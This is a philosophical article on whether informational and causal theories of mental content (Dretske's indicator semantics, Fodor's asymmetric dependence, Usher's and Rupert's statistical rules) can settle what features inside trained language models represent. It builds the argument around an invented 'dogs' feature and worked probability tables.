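# Informational and Causal Theories of Content for Trained Networks

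## Features, content and what a theory has to explain

Informational and causal theories of content are attempts to explain how a physical state can be about something. On these theories, a state is about a condition in the world because it reliably occurs with that condition or because that condition causes it. Philosophers, mostly philosophers of mind, developed the theories from the late 1970s onwards to explain the thoughts of people and animals. The same question now arises for trained neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal mechanisms produce its output, routinely describe parts of a network as being about things such as the Golden Gate Bridge, positive sentiment or the truth of a statement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that explaining a network this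 way relies on claims about what its parts represent, and that philosophers have long argued over what makes something represent one thing rather than another.

### From text to activations

Engineers train a language model mainly to predict written text. The model splits a passage into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones below it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a₀ = x and aₙ = fₙ(aₙ₋₁), where x is the input and fₙ is the function that the nth layer applies. The numbers aₙ are that layer's activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the functions fₙ to improve the predictions, and nobody decides what a given number should stand for.

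A feature is a measurable internal variable of the network, usually a direction in its activations. Projecting the activations onto that direction gives a single number, and the feature "fires" when that number is high. Early work on image models looked for features in single neurons, such as one for red or one for vertical edges. Features in larger models did not match single neurons so neatly, and many researchers now suppose that a network represents its features as almost-perpendicular directions spread over many neurons. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of the activations as a feature and require further evidence to establish whether it is meaningful. Their definition is a good starting point because it assumes nothing about what features represent.

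A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. For example, to find where a model keeps track of whether it will refuse a request, they collect prompts, label each by whether the model refused, and train the probe to predict the label from one layer's activations. If the probe succeeds, the probability of refusal given those activations, p(y | h), differs from the overall probability of refusal, p(y). As Joshi and colleagues stress, this result justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet the claim that the layer represents or computes it. Earlier layers might encode something else that causes both the activations and the refusal.

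A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labelled examples, is a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, while staying as close as possible to the original. Researchers, or another model they use, then read the passages on which a feature fires and give it a feature label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. Anthropic's own summary describes a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that fires on discussions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, among other inputs. Such results call for caution, because one feature may split into several finer ones depending on the experimenters' choices, and no agreed principle settles which dictionary is right. High scores for labels are also easier to get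 than they seem. A label scores well if it predicts when the feature fires on new text, and Joshi and colleagues cite work in which random structure also got high scores.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation and observe the effect on later processing and output. They may delete a component (ablation), replace its activation with one taken from another input (patching), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). They then compare p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of the output after the activations are set to h′. Anthropic used this kind of intervention to make Golden Gate Claude, a briefly available version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. A successful intervention shows that changing this part of the network changes the output on the prompts tested. It does not show whether the effect holds for other prompts, or whether changing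 a different part would have had the same effect.

### Content and the possibility of error

The content of a state is what it represents, and it determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. Many things reliably occur together without one representing the other, so philosophers usually distinguish representation from mere correlation by whether the state can be mistaken.

The usual starting point is Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which distinguishes two uses of the verb "to mean". In the first, which Grice called natural meaning, one cannot say that a patient's spots meant measles but that he did not have measles. In the second, nonnatural meaning, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and one can add that it isn't, because the conductor has made a mistake. Later writers mostly illustrate natural meaning with smoke. Smoke over a forest means fire only if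 there is a fire. If it comes from a smoke machine, it never meant fire, so it did not misrepresent anything. The sentence "the forest is on fire", however, keeps its meaning when there is no fire, which is why it can be false.

Thoughts can be false, as sentences can, but information in the sense these theories use cannot. Fred Dretske, the American philosopher who built the best-known informational theory, makes this point in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) by comparing false information to a decoy duck, which is not a duck. The theories therefore have to start from a relation that leaves no room for falsehood and explain states that can be false, and nearly all their difficulties come from this.

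Philosophers distinguish a vehicle, the thing that represents, from its content, which is what it represents. The word "red" printed in black ink is a vehicle, and its content is the color red. Williams and colleagues criticize interpretability researchers for using "feature" for both, sometimes for a direction in the activations and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Here "feature" always means the vehicle. The distinction separates the question of which direction carries a given content from the similar-sounding question of what content a given direction carries. Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions all measure vehicles and the statistical and causal relations they stand in. Determining a vehicle's content from those measurements requires a theory.

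### What would count as an explanation

Such a theory must not presuppose what it is meant to explain. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) says that a theory should complete the statement "R represents S if and only if C", where C contains no word such as "means", "refers", "believes" or "intends". The requirement responds to the worry that meaning may have no place in the natural order. A condition stated in terms of causes, laws or probabilities would remove that worry.

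Grice's account of nonnatural meaning fails this test, which it was not designed to pass, because it explains meaning through intentions, and intentions already have content. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognising that intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes a related distinction between derived and underived meaning. The sign "%" means percent because people have agreed to use it that way, whereas a person's thoughts do not seem to depend on any such agreement. A feature label is like the "%" sign. If a feature were about dogs only because a researcher had labelled it "dogs", its content would be derived from the researcher. A causal theory applied to networks is meant to determine whether the feature would have been about dogs even if nobody had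 ever looked at it.

Modern causal and informational theories of content start with Dennis Stampe, who in 1977 asked what makes a photograph of one identical twin a photograph of Judy and not of her sister Trudy. The picture looks like both twins, but it is of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Stampe also saw that some causes of a representation have nothing to do with its content (a blow to the head might make someone think of a dog), and suggested that normal conditions, or the representation's function, might pick out the relevant causes. In his 1981 book, Dretske replaced bare causation with an informational relation. On his account, roughly, a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal makes it certain, and the content of a belief is tied to the information that an internal structure came to carry during learning. Fodor argued in 1984 that neither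 proposal had yet explained how a representation could be false, though he thought a broadly causal theory was the best hope. He gave his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and the title essay of *A Theory of Content* (1990), arguing that the other causes of a state depend on the cause that fixes its content, which does not depend on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the three also differ on the basic relation, which is a causal relation between individuals for Stampe, a lawful connection between properties for Fodor, and an informational connection for Dretske.

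### Feature D

A text-trained model might have a feature, D, labelled "dogs". D fires on passages about dogs, such as breeders' guides, veterinary advice and stories with a spaniel in them. It sometimes fires on passages about wolves too. It also fires when researchers switch it on by hand, for instance while the model is processing a passage on tax law.

D is invented, but real features are, if anything, messier. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical review of the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, argues against naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly. It reports that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge.

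A causal theorist has to justify the claim that when D fires on a passage about wolves, it misrepresents the passage as being about dogs. Suppose that of every 1,000 times D fires on ordinary text, 900 are on passages about dogs and 100 are on passages about wolves. If D is about dogs because passages about dogs cause it to fire, then the other 100 firings look like errors. But passages about wolves cause D to fire just as lawfully. Given that D fires, the probability that the passage is about dogs is 0.9, while the probability that it is about dogs or wolves is 1. If a state's content is the condition it correlates with best, D means "dogs or wolves", and all 1,000 firings are correct. This is the disjunction problem, in the form that Fodor made famous. The same argument applies to any supposed error, since whatever caused it can be added to the disjunction.

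When researchers switch D on by hand, their action is as much a cause of D's activation as dogs or wolves are, so it would stretch the content to "dogs or wolves or somebody interfering". The older literature has a similar case, with microelectrodes in the brain. This interference is easier to exclude than wolves are. Because it bypasses the text, a theorist might plausibly rule it out by counting only causes that arrive through the model's input, but that restriction would not exclude wolves, which activate D through the input just as dogs do.

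The problem also arises when there is no mistake. If someone asks what kind of animal is named Fido, the question may well make a listener think of dogs, and D might likewise fire on a riddle about an animal that barks. A theory still has to explain why D's content does not include riddles.

Even if D never fired on wolves, a theory would still have to explain which link in a causal chain D is about. This is the problem of distance. When a person sees a dog and thinks about it, the thought covaries with the dog, but also with the light, the image on the retina and the early stages of vision. In Dretske's doorbell example, the sound that reaches the ear carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and thereby the information that somebody is pressing the button. For D, the chain runs from an animal to a person who wrote about it, then to a passage on a certain topic and the words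 on the page. D might be about the word "dog", the passage's topic or the animal. The first two are text conditions, which are facts about the writing that the model receives. The third is a world condition, which is a fact about what the writing describes.

The choice matters, because each candidate sorts D's firings into correct and mistaken ones differently:

| D fires on | The word "dog" occurs | The passage is about dogs | The passage describes a real dog | The passage is about dogs or wolves |
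|---|---|---|---|---|
| a true English report about a lost dog, which uses the word | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| a true report in French about a lost dog | mistaken | correct | correct | correct |
| an English story about an invented dog, which uses the word | correct | correct | mistaken | correct |
| a true report about a wolf, without the word "dog" | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
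| a passage on tax law, with D switched on by hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

D's activations are the same in every column. Two researchers could agree on exactly when D fires and what effects it has, and still disagree about how often it is wrong.

No solution is generally accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that proposals for picking out the right causes repeatedly risk relying on the meaning they are supposed to explain. On Dretske's indicator semantics, a state indicates a condition only if, given the background, the state never occurs without that condition. Statistical versions require only a probabilistic relation, or pick out the strongest cause. On Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, whether D is about dogs depends on whether wolves would stop activating D if dogs did, while dogs would still activate it if wolves did not. Other philosophers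 think that no amount of covariation is enough, and that D is about dogs only if later parts of the network use it accordingly. On the most deflationary view, "dogs" is an explanatory gloss that a theorist adds to make the computation intelligible, and is not part of the computation itself.

When applied to states inside a text-trained model, these positions disagree about whether writing carries information about dogs or only about what people write, and about whether the circumstances of training or those of later use fix a feature's content. They also disagree about features that seem to separate true statements from false ones, which may track the truth or what people would say. Features for dragons are another point of disagreement, since no dragon ever caused them.

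## Indicator semantics and network activations

The strictest informational theory is the one in Dretske's 1981 book, *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, and several later theories relax or supplement it. Dretske borrowed from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to measure how much a channel transmits on average. Engineers need such averages, but an average has no content. Nobody can average the news of a stroke and the news of a wedding. Dretske therefore defined what a single signal carries. For a signal r, a source s and a receiver who already knows k,

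r carries the information that s is F if and only if P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if, given its reading, the probability that there is some is 1. The gauge need not detect petrol whenever there is some, so it may stick at empty half the time and still carry this information whenever it reads above empty. By the same rule, a feature could miss most passages about dogs and still carry the information that a passage is about dogs every time it fires.

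The condition P(s is F | k) < 1 excludes anything that already had a probability of 1 before the signal arrived. Someone who knows who won an election gets no information about the winner from the next day's headline. No signal carries the information that 7 is prime, because the probability of that is always 1.

The definition includes k because the same signal can carry different information for different receivers. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, gives the example of someone who knows that Dick Cheney comes from either Texas or Wyoming. This person, on hearing that Cheney is not from Texas, has the information that he is from Wyoming, while someone without the background knowledge has only the information that he is not from Texas. Because k refers to what the receiver already knows, the definition might seem to presuppose the sort of state it should help to explain.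 Dretske replies that the receiver acquired k through earlier signals, to which the same definition applies, so applying the definition repeatedly eliminates k.

In a network, other activations can take the place of k. Suppose again that of 1,000 firings of D, the feature labelled "dogs", 900 are on passages about dogs and 100 on passages about wolves, and that another feature, W, fires on all the wolf passages and none of the dog passages. D's firing alone carries only the information that the passage is about dogs or wolves. But relative to the fact that W is not firing, it carries the information that the passage is about dogs. A later layer that receives both features can therefore get more information from D than a researcher who looks at D alone. The definition does not specify which other activations count as already available.

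Dretske also required the probabilities to reflect a lawful dependence. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it is in, but not about the room next door, even if that room is also at 72°F. The thermometer would give the same reading if the room next door were colder. Similarly, D might fire only on past-tense passages in some test set by coincidence. Researchers can check this by rewriting the passages in the present tense. If D still fires, it did not carry information about the tense.

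### Nested information and digital form

A signal that carries one piece of information also carries others. Whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Dretske calls such information nested. A state's content doesn't include all the information the state carries. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his utterance may carry the information that he speaks English, but that is not what it means. A theory of content therefore has to select one piece of the information that a state carries.

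In *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) distinguishes between carrying information in digital and analog form. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no information about s beyond what is nested in s's being F. If it also carries more specific information about s, it carries the information that s is F in analog form. The statement that a cup has coffee in it carries only that information about the cup, so it carries it in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries the same information in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what the cup looks like. To a first approximation, Dretske identifies the content of a belief with the information that the internal structure carries in digital form.

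Dretske models the conversion from analog to digital form with a car whose speedometer controls four warning tones. The speedometer registers any of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles an hour, and so carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49. It narrows 100 possibilities to 25, and so carries 2 bits. At 43 miles an hour, the speedometer carries the information that the speed is between 25 and 49 in analog form, along with the exact speed, while the tone carries it in digital form. The conversion has discarded about 4.6 bits. Dretske argues that classification requires such a loss, since a system that passed on everything it received would never treat 32 and 43 miles an hour as the same.

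However, this rule can select only from the information that a signal carries. When D fires, the most specific thing certain about the passage's topic is that it is dogs or wolves. The rule therefore makes "dogs or wolves" the content of D, which is the disjunction the theory needed to avoid.

Conditions that go together by law raise a further difficulty. Any sample of water contains oxygen, so a child who learns to recognise water receives the information that oxygen is present every time. Dretske answers that the child has not become sensitive to oxygen. One can show this by testing the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. The child's sensitivity depends on which properties of the signal cause the response. Researchers can test a network's feature the same way. If every passage about dogs is also about a four-legged animal, they can check whether the feature responds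 to passages about horses. The test needs a passage that meets one condition but not the other, so it would not work for two conditions that no passage could separate.

### The case for certainty

Dretske's first reason for requiring a probability of 1 is that, with any lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Suppose the threshold were 0.9, and a firing of D made it 0.9 probable that the passage is about dogs and 0.9 probable that it is in English. If the two are independent given the firing, the probability of both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. D would then carry the information that the passage is about dogs and that it is in English, but not the information that it is an English passage about dogs. Dretske, whose own example used probabilities of 0.91 and a threshold of 0.9, found this unacceptable. The same problem arises for any threshold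 strictly between 0 and 1, because the square of such a number is smaller than the number itself.

Dretske pointed out that small losses accumulate when one signal informs about another in a chain, and that any probability threshold below 1 weakens the connection between information and knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws a ball without looking does not know that it is red. Dretske saw no reason to say that this person has the information that it is red.

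Requiring a probability of exactly 1 has serious drawbacks. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 firings of D were on passages about something other than dogs. Given a firing, the probability that the passage is about dogs would be 0.997. Since this is less than 1, no firing would carry the information that the passage is about dogs, even when the passage is about dogs. Testing could not establish a probability of exactly 1 either. If D fired 1,000 times on randomly chosen passages without error, the data would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

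In his 1983 commentary *Probability and information*, Suppes objected that people and scientists constantly speak of information where there is no certainty. A lawyer's office can have information about his travel plans without knowing exactly where he is. Particle counters always miss some particles and register some that are not there, and Suppes thought it absurd to say that experiments with them convey no information. He was not troubled by the result about conjunctions, since people normally trust a conclusion less when it depends on more premises. He was also not troubled by the losses along a chain, which are expected in real copying.

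Suppes is surely right about how people use the word, but that doesn't make the looser relation a good basis for content, and Dretske had a partial defence of the strict one. He calculated the probabilities while holding fixed certain background circumstances, which he called channel conditions, so the mere possibility of a voltmeter's spring breaking does not count against its readings. This is of limited help with D, because a passage about wolves is ordinary input, not a fault like a broken spring. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that the strict requirement is unrealistic in general, because even with background conditions fixed, it is extremely difficult to find two states in nature where one makes the other certain.

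### Choosing a threshold

Suppes also complained that Dretske had neglected continuous quantities, and activations are continuous. D's value may be 0.4 on one passage and 7.2 on another, and "D fires" means only that the value exceeds some threshold. The choice of threshold affects what D carries, as these invented figures show:

| D counts as firing when its value is | Firings | On passages about dogs | Proportion |
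|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |
| above 2 | 500 | 485 | 0.97 |
| above 5 | 150 | 150 | 1.00 |

With the threshold at 5, D appears to satisfy Dretske's definition, though it misses 750 of the 900 passages about dogs that it detected before. One could treat strong and weak activations as different signals, and say that only strong activations carry the information that the passage is about dogs.

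In *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske considers a similar case. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo naming the person selected. Each selection generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Because Barbara is in delicate health, they agree to write "Herman" if she is selected. A memo naming Herman now leaves two possibilities open, and the average information transmitted falls to 2.75 bits. But a memo naming Nancy still guarantees that Nancy was selected. In 1981 Dretske concluded from this that the average was irrelevant and that the memo about Nancy carried the full information. In the later chapter he presents the issue as a choice, because an employer who trusted every memo would also have trusted the misleading one. The same issue arises for D. If later layers respond in the same way to weak and strong activations, the reliability of the strong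 ones makes no difference to the computation.

The mechanism that turns speeds into tones is part of the car, whereas the threshold in the table exists only in the researchers' analysis, unless some later part of the network ignores values below 5. Without such a mechanism, the signal is the exact value, such as 7.2. This value may carry information more specific than the fact that the passage is about dogs. If so, it carries the information about dogs only in analog form.

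### What processing adds

Once training is over and the weights are fixed, a language model's activations depend on nothing but the passage it receives. This limits what they can carry. The mutual information between two variables, written I(W; X), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. According to the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on W only through X, then

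I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; X).

Here W can be any condition at the source of the passage, X the passage itself, and Z the activations of any layer. The inequality holds because the information that X and Z together carry about W can be split in two ways. It equals I(W; X) + I(W; Z | X), where the second term is 0 because the activations add no information about W once the passage is known. It also equals I(W; Z) + I(W; X | Z), where the second term cannot be negative. So I(W; Z) cannot be larger than I(W; X).

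Similarly, the network cannot indicate anything about the source that the text did not already indicate. If a certain state of a layer guarantees that a condition holds, then the condition holds whenever a passage produces that state, so each of those passages already guaranteed it.

Given a passage that mentions the city where the Eiffel Tower stands but never names it, a language model can compute that the city is Paris. The description already determines the city, given where the tower is, and training stored the tower's location in the weights. In Dretske's terms, the weights belong with k, the background against which a signal carries information, and the passage did not transmit what they store.

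The amount of information in a network's activations is a poor measure of what the network has learned, because an encrypted copy of a passage carries all the information in the original, and the activations of a network with random weights may do so too. Processing can, however, make information easier to extract. Suppose the sentence "It is (not) true that she does (not) own a dog" appears equally often with both negations, neither, only the first or only the second. It affirms that she owns a dog if it contains both or neither. One layer has a number for each negation, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, gets at most three of the four versions right from these two numbers. If the next layer computes a third number that is 1 when exactly one negation is present and 0 otherwise, a linear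 classifier can get all four right, even though both layers carry the same 1 bit of information about whether the sentence affirms that she owns a dog.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) developed a measure for this difference in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They begin with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(Y) is the lowest average cost, in bits, at which a member of V can predict a property Y without the activations A, and H_V(Y | A) is the lowest average cost with them. The usable information is the difference:

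I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A).

Processing cannot increase usable information if V includes every possible predictor, since usable information then equals mutual information, but it can if V is more restricted. In the example of the negations, suppose that V contains linear classifiers that output a probability, and that the loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to the right answer. At the first layer, no classifier in V has a lower average loss than one that always answers 50%, because any reduction in loss on three versions is at least offset by an increase on the fourth. The usable information therefore rises from 0 bits at the first layer to 1 bit at the next.

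In 2020, researchers disagreed about what a probe should measure. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probes should estimate mutual information, and that one should therefore use the best-performing probe available, however complex. They acknowledged that, by the data-processing inequality, a model's activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, wanted to measure effort as well. They counted the bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe or train the probe. They found that accuracy alone often did not clearly favour a trained network over a randomly initialised one.

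The dispute leaves a theory of content with an awkward choice between information in Dretske's sense and usable information. Dretske's definition concerns the quantity Pimentel and colleagues wanted to estimate, since it includes information however hard it is to extract. Dretske insisted that information exists whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. Usable information reveals more about what the network has done, but its amount depends on the choice of V. One could match V to what the next layer can compute, so that the choice would reflect a fact about the network. But then the theory would no longer rest on covariation alone, because it would also refer to the part of the network that receives the signal.

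### Do probes show that language models meet the condition?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein make the most direct case that language models satisfy informational theories. They note that philosophers define carrying information in terms of probabilities, though some definitions require certainty and others only a raised probability. Probes test for this kind of connection. If a classifier with access only to the activations predicts a condition almost perfectly, the activations must at least share mutual information with that condition. They cite probes for grammatical number and tense, and probes that recovered the board position with an error rate of 1.7% from Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves. They conclude that if representation is a matter of carrying information, there is no special barrier to representation in language models.

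How much this establishes depends on the definition. The 1.7% error rate is the probe's, so it does not show that the activations fail Dretske's strict condition. The list of moves completely determines the position, so if the activations preserve the list, they determine the position too, and a better probe might recover it without error. The result therefore neither confirms nor refutes that the activations meet the strict condition. It is excellent evidence that they meet the weaker one, because a probe's success sets a lower limit on the mutual information. But the weaker condition is so easy to satisfy that a text file containing the list of moves also satisfies it.

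Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge part of this problem. They treat carrying information as one of five conditions, and they grant that a clever probe could recover the moves from the activations and work out the position itself. Their main reply appeals to interventions. They also suggest that unsupervised methods, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, partly remove the worry. Activation oracles are language models that Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The suggestion is plausible for sparse autoencoders, which find features without labelled examples. It is less plausible for activation oracles, because an oracle has abundant knowledge of its own, and a correct answer may depend more on that knowledge than on the activations it was given.

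Some probing results are better evidence than the informational condition would suggest. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. The probes also worked on places that were not in their training data. They could not have memorised the coordinates of those places, so the model's activations must already reflect something of their geographical arrangement. Usable information captures this, but mutual information does not. London's latitude is the same in every passage, so the name "London" has as much mutual information with it as the activations do.

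### Information and error

A feature that satisfied Dretske's definition perfectly would still not represent anything, because information cannot be false. If D's content were just the information it carries on each occasion, then on a passage about wolves it would not have the content "dogs", and so could not be wrong. Sebastián and Artiga count the impossibility of misrepresentation and the rarity of certainty as the theory's two deep problems.

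Dretske responded by distinguishing a type of structure from its particular occurrences. Blue ink at a given place on a map means that there is water there, because mapmakers have given blue ink the job of carrying that information. If a careless mapmaker puts blue ink where there is only desert, that patch carries no information about water but still means water, so the map is wrong. Dretske thought that learning gives internal structures a comparable role. A child who has learned to recognise birds and then calls an airplane a bird has used a structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird. This occurrence does not carry that information but still means that the thing is a bird, so the child has a false belief.

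The role must therefore come from something other than the information a structure carries on the occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a column of mercury whose height depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure. Whether the column measures temperature or pressure depends on its function. Nobody assigned a function to D, so a defender of indicator semantics has to find one in how training produced D or in how the rest of the network uses it.

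Dropping the requirement of certainty would also allow misrepresentation, since D could then be about dogs and still fire mistakenly on passages about wolves. But the disjunction problem would return. "Dogs or wolves" is more probable than "dogs" when D fires, so we would need another reason to prefer "dogs".

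## Statistical versions based on probability and strongest cause

The loosest statistical theory would let a state represent any condition it is positively correlated with, meaning that the condition is more probable when the state occurs than when it does not. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that such a theory allows misrepresentation. But D may be positively correlated with wolves as well as dogs, so a statistical theory needs a rule for choosing among a state's correlates, and the proposed rules sometimes select different ones.

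An invented set of 10,000 passages shows how they differ. Fifty of them contain the question "Which animal barks?" and are listed in the table separately from passages about dogs. D fires on 1,100 of the 10,000 passages, or 11%.

| Passages | Number | D fires on | Triggering rate | Share of D's firings | Log ratio (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about dogs | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 81.8% | 3.03 | 0.31 |
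| about wolves | 200 | 60 | 30% | 5.5% | 1.45 | 0.004 |
| asking "Which animal barks?" | 50 | 50 | 100% | 4.5% | 3.18 | 0.016 |
| others | 8,750 | 90 | 1% | 8.2% | −3.42 | 0.34 |

The triggering rate is the probability that D fires, given a passage of that sort. The share of firings is the probability that a passage is of that sort, given that D fires. The log ratio is the base-2 logarithm of the share of firings divided by the prior probability that a passage is of that sort. For dogs it is log₂(0.818/0.1), or about 3.03 bits.

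### Changes in probability

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied how signals can acquire meaning among animals or simple machines that have made no agreement about them. He identifies a signal's content with the whole list of changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible states of the world:

⟨log P(S₁ | signal)/P(S₁), log P(S₂ | signal)/P(S₂), ...⟩.

For D, this is the log-ratio column of the table. A signal has the content of an ordinary statement only if it rules out some states by reducing their probability to 0, and D doesn't rule out any. Even when a signal does rule out states, the statement could not be false, because a signal that occurs in a state cannot reduce that state's probability to 0.

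Skyrms gives a separate account of error, on which a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. By this standard, D misinforms when it fires on a passage about wolves, because it makes dogs more probable. But it also misinforms when it fires on a passage about dogs, because it makes wolves and the question more probable. This standard may be acceptable in a theory of how signals evolve, where misinformation can come in degrees, but it does not justify the claim that D is right about the dog passage and wrong about the wolf passage.

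Nicholas Shea's definition in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is looser still. A state carries correlational information about a condition if its occurrence raises or lowers the condition's probability. Shea adds that a system can exploit the correlation only if it holds for a single underlying reason across the relevant cases, which excludes coincidences. D carries correlational information about all four sorts of passage in the table. Shea accepts this result because, on his view, the way a system uses correlational information determines which part of it is content.

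### Usher's rule and mutual information

The psychologist Marius Usher wanted statistics alone to make the choice. In the theory of Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state the theory as two comparisons. A state R represents S if

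1. S makes R more probable than anything else does, and
2. R makes S more probable than any other state of the system does.

The first comparison excludes wolves because they trigger D only 30% of the time, while dogs trigger it 90% of the time. The second excludes states that are too general. A feature that fires on all mammals might respond to dogs more reliably than to anything else, but it would not represent dogs, because a passage is more likely to be about dogs when D fires than when this feature does.

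In the table, however, the first comparison selects the question "Which animal barks?" because it triggers D every time. Suppose that another feature fires on 500 passages containing questions, including all 50 that contain this one. The question is then 10% probable given that feature but only 4.5% probable given D, so it fails the second comparison. Dogs have already failed the first, so D would represent nothing, which is an even worse result.

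This is surprising, because the mutual information between D and dogs is about 20 times the mutual information between D and the question. The explanation is that the term covers two quantities. Usher's measure is the log ratio for one state and one class of objects, which one can write in either direction:

log P(R | S)/P(R) = log P(S | R)/P(S).

Since P(R) is the same for every S, this measure ranks candidates in the same order as their triggering rates. Mutual information in Shannon's usual sense is an average of such log ratios over the four combinations of D firing or not and S holding or not, weighted by how often each occurs. A condition that holds in few passages therefore contributes little, even if it triggers D reliably. The question, which appears in fifty passages, has a log ratio of 3.18 but coincides with a firing in only 0.5% of passages, so it contributes 0.016 bits. Dogs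 coincide with a firing in 9% of passages and contribute 0.27 bits.

The average in the last column is highest for the "others" because mutual information measures how strongly two things depend on each other, regardless of whether the correlation is positive or negative. A passage is much more likely to be one of the others when D is inactive. A rule based on the average must therefore also require a positive correlation.

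Usher had a good reason to start from the object, since a vulnerable animal may raise many false alarms. Suppose that a predator is present on 1% of occasions, and that the animal's alarm state occurs on 95% of those and on 10% of harmless ones. Only about 9% of the alarms are then due to predators, so a rule that picked the most frequent cause would make the alarm mean that no predator is present. Yet predators trigger the alarm far more reliably than harmless occasions do. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher 2004) adds that such errors are part of the normal operation of a noisy system that classifies by probability, and need not be malfunctions. This fits D, since the network isn't malfunctioning when D fires on a passage about wolves.

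Artiga and Sebastián object that the second comparison allows only one state to represent a given thing, although the brain may represent an object's path both by sight and by hearing. The same problem arises in language models, where each layer passes much of its information to the next. If a passage is 82% likely to be about dogs when D fires and 85% likely when a similar feature fires in a later layer, the comparison implies that only the later feature represents dogs, which is implausible.

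### The most efficient cause

The philosopher Robert Rupert uses triggering rates directly. In *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999), he proposes that a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members cause it most efficiently. A kind's success rate for a term is the number of times its members have caused that term, divided by the number of times they have caused any term. Rupert's thoughts of horses mostly come from other thoughts or from conversation, and horses might cause only 5% of them. But when a horse makes him think of anything, he nearly always thinks of a horse, so the success rate is probably above 99%. In a network, every passage makes at least one feature fire, so the denominator for a kind of passage is the number of passages of that kind.

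Rupert applies the rule only to simple terms whose reference does not depend on the thinker's intentions. He doubts that many adult human terms qualify, but suggests that an infant's term for physical objects probably does. Features inside a network may qualify more easily, because a network does not seem to have intentions about what they refer to.

The winning rate need not be high, only significantly higher than the others. Rupert uses this comparison to rule out the heart, which contributes causally to every thought but equally to all of them, and so has a low success rate for any one. The same reply would work for a drug with diffuse effects, but not for steering, where researchers turn on D and nothing else. Only actual causes count towards a success rate, so steering is irrelevant to a model that nobody has steered. In a model with a history of steering, the intervention would be D's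 most efficient cause, and Rupert would have to exclude it by arguing that it is not a natural kind.

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa raise the objection that the table illustrates. A child may hear "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" far more often than it meets a pig, and may not recognise the pigs it does meet. The question would then be a more efficient cause of the child's thoughts of pigs than pigs are, and the thoughts would be about the question. For D, the rates are 100% and 90%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since a feature that fired on such questions 90% of the time would fire on all 50 in only about one of every 200 trials.

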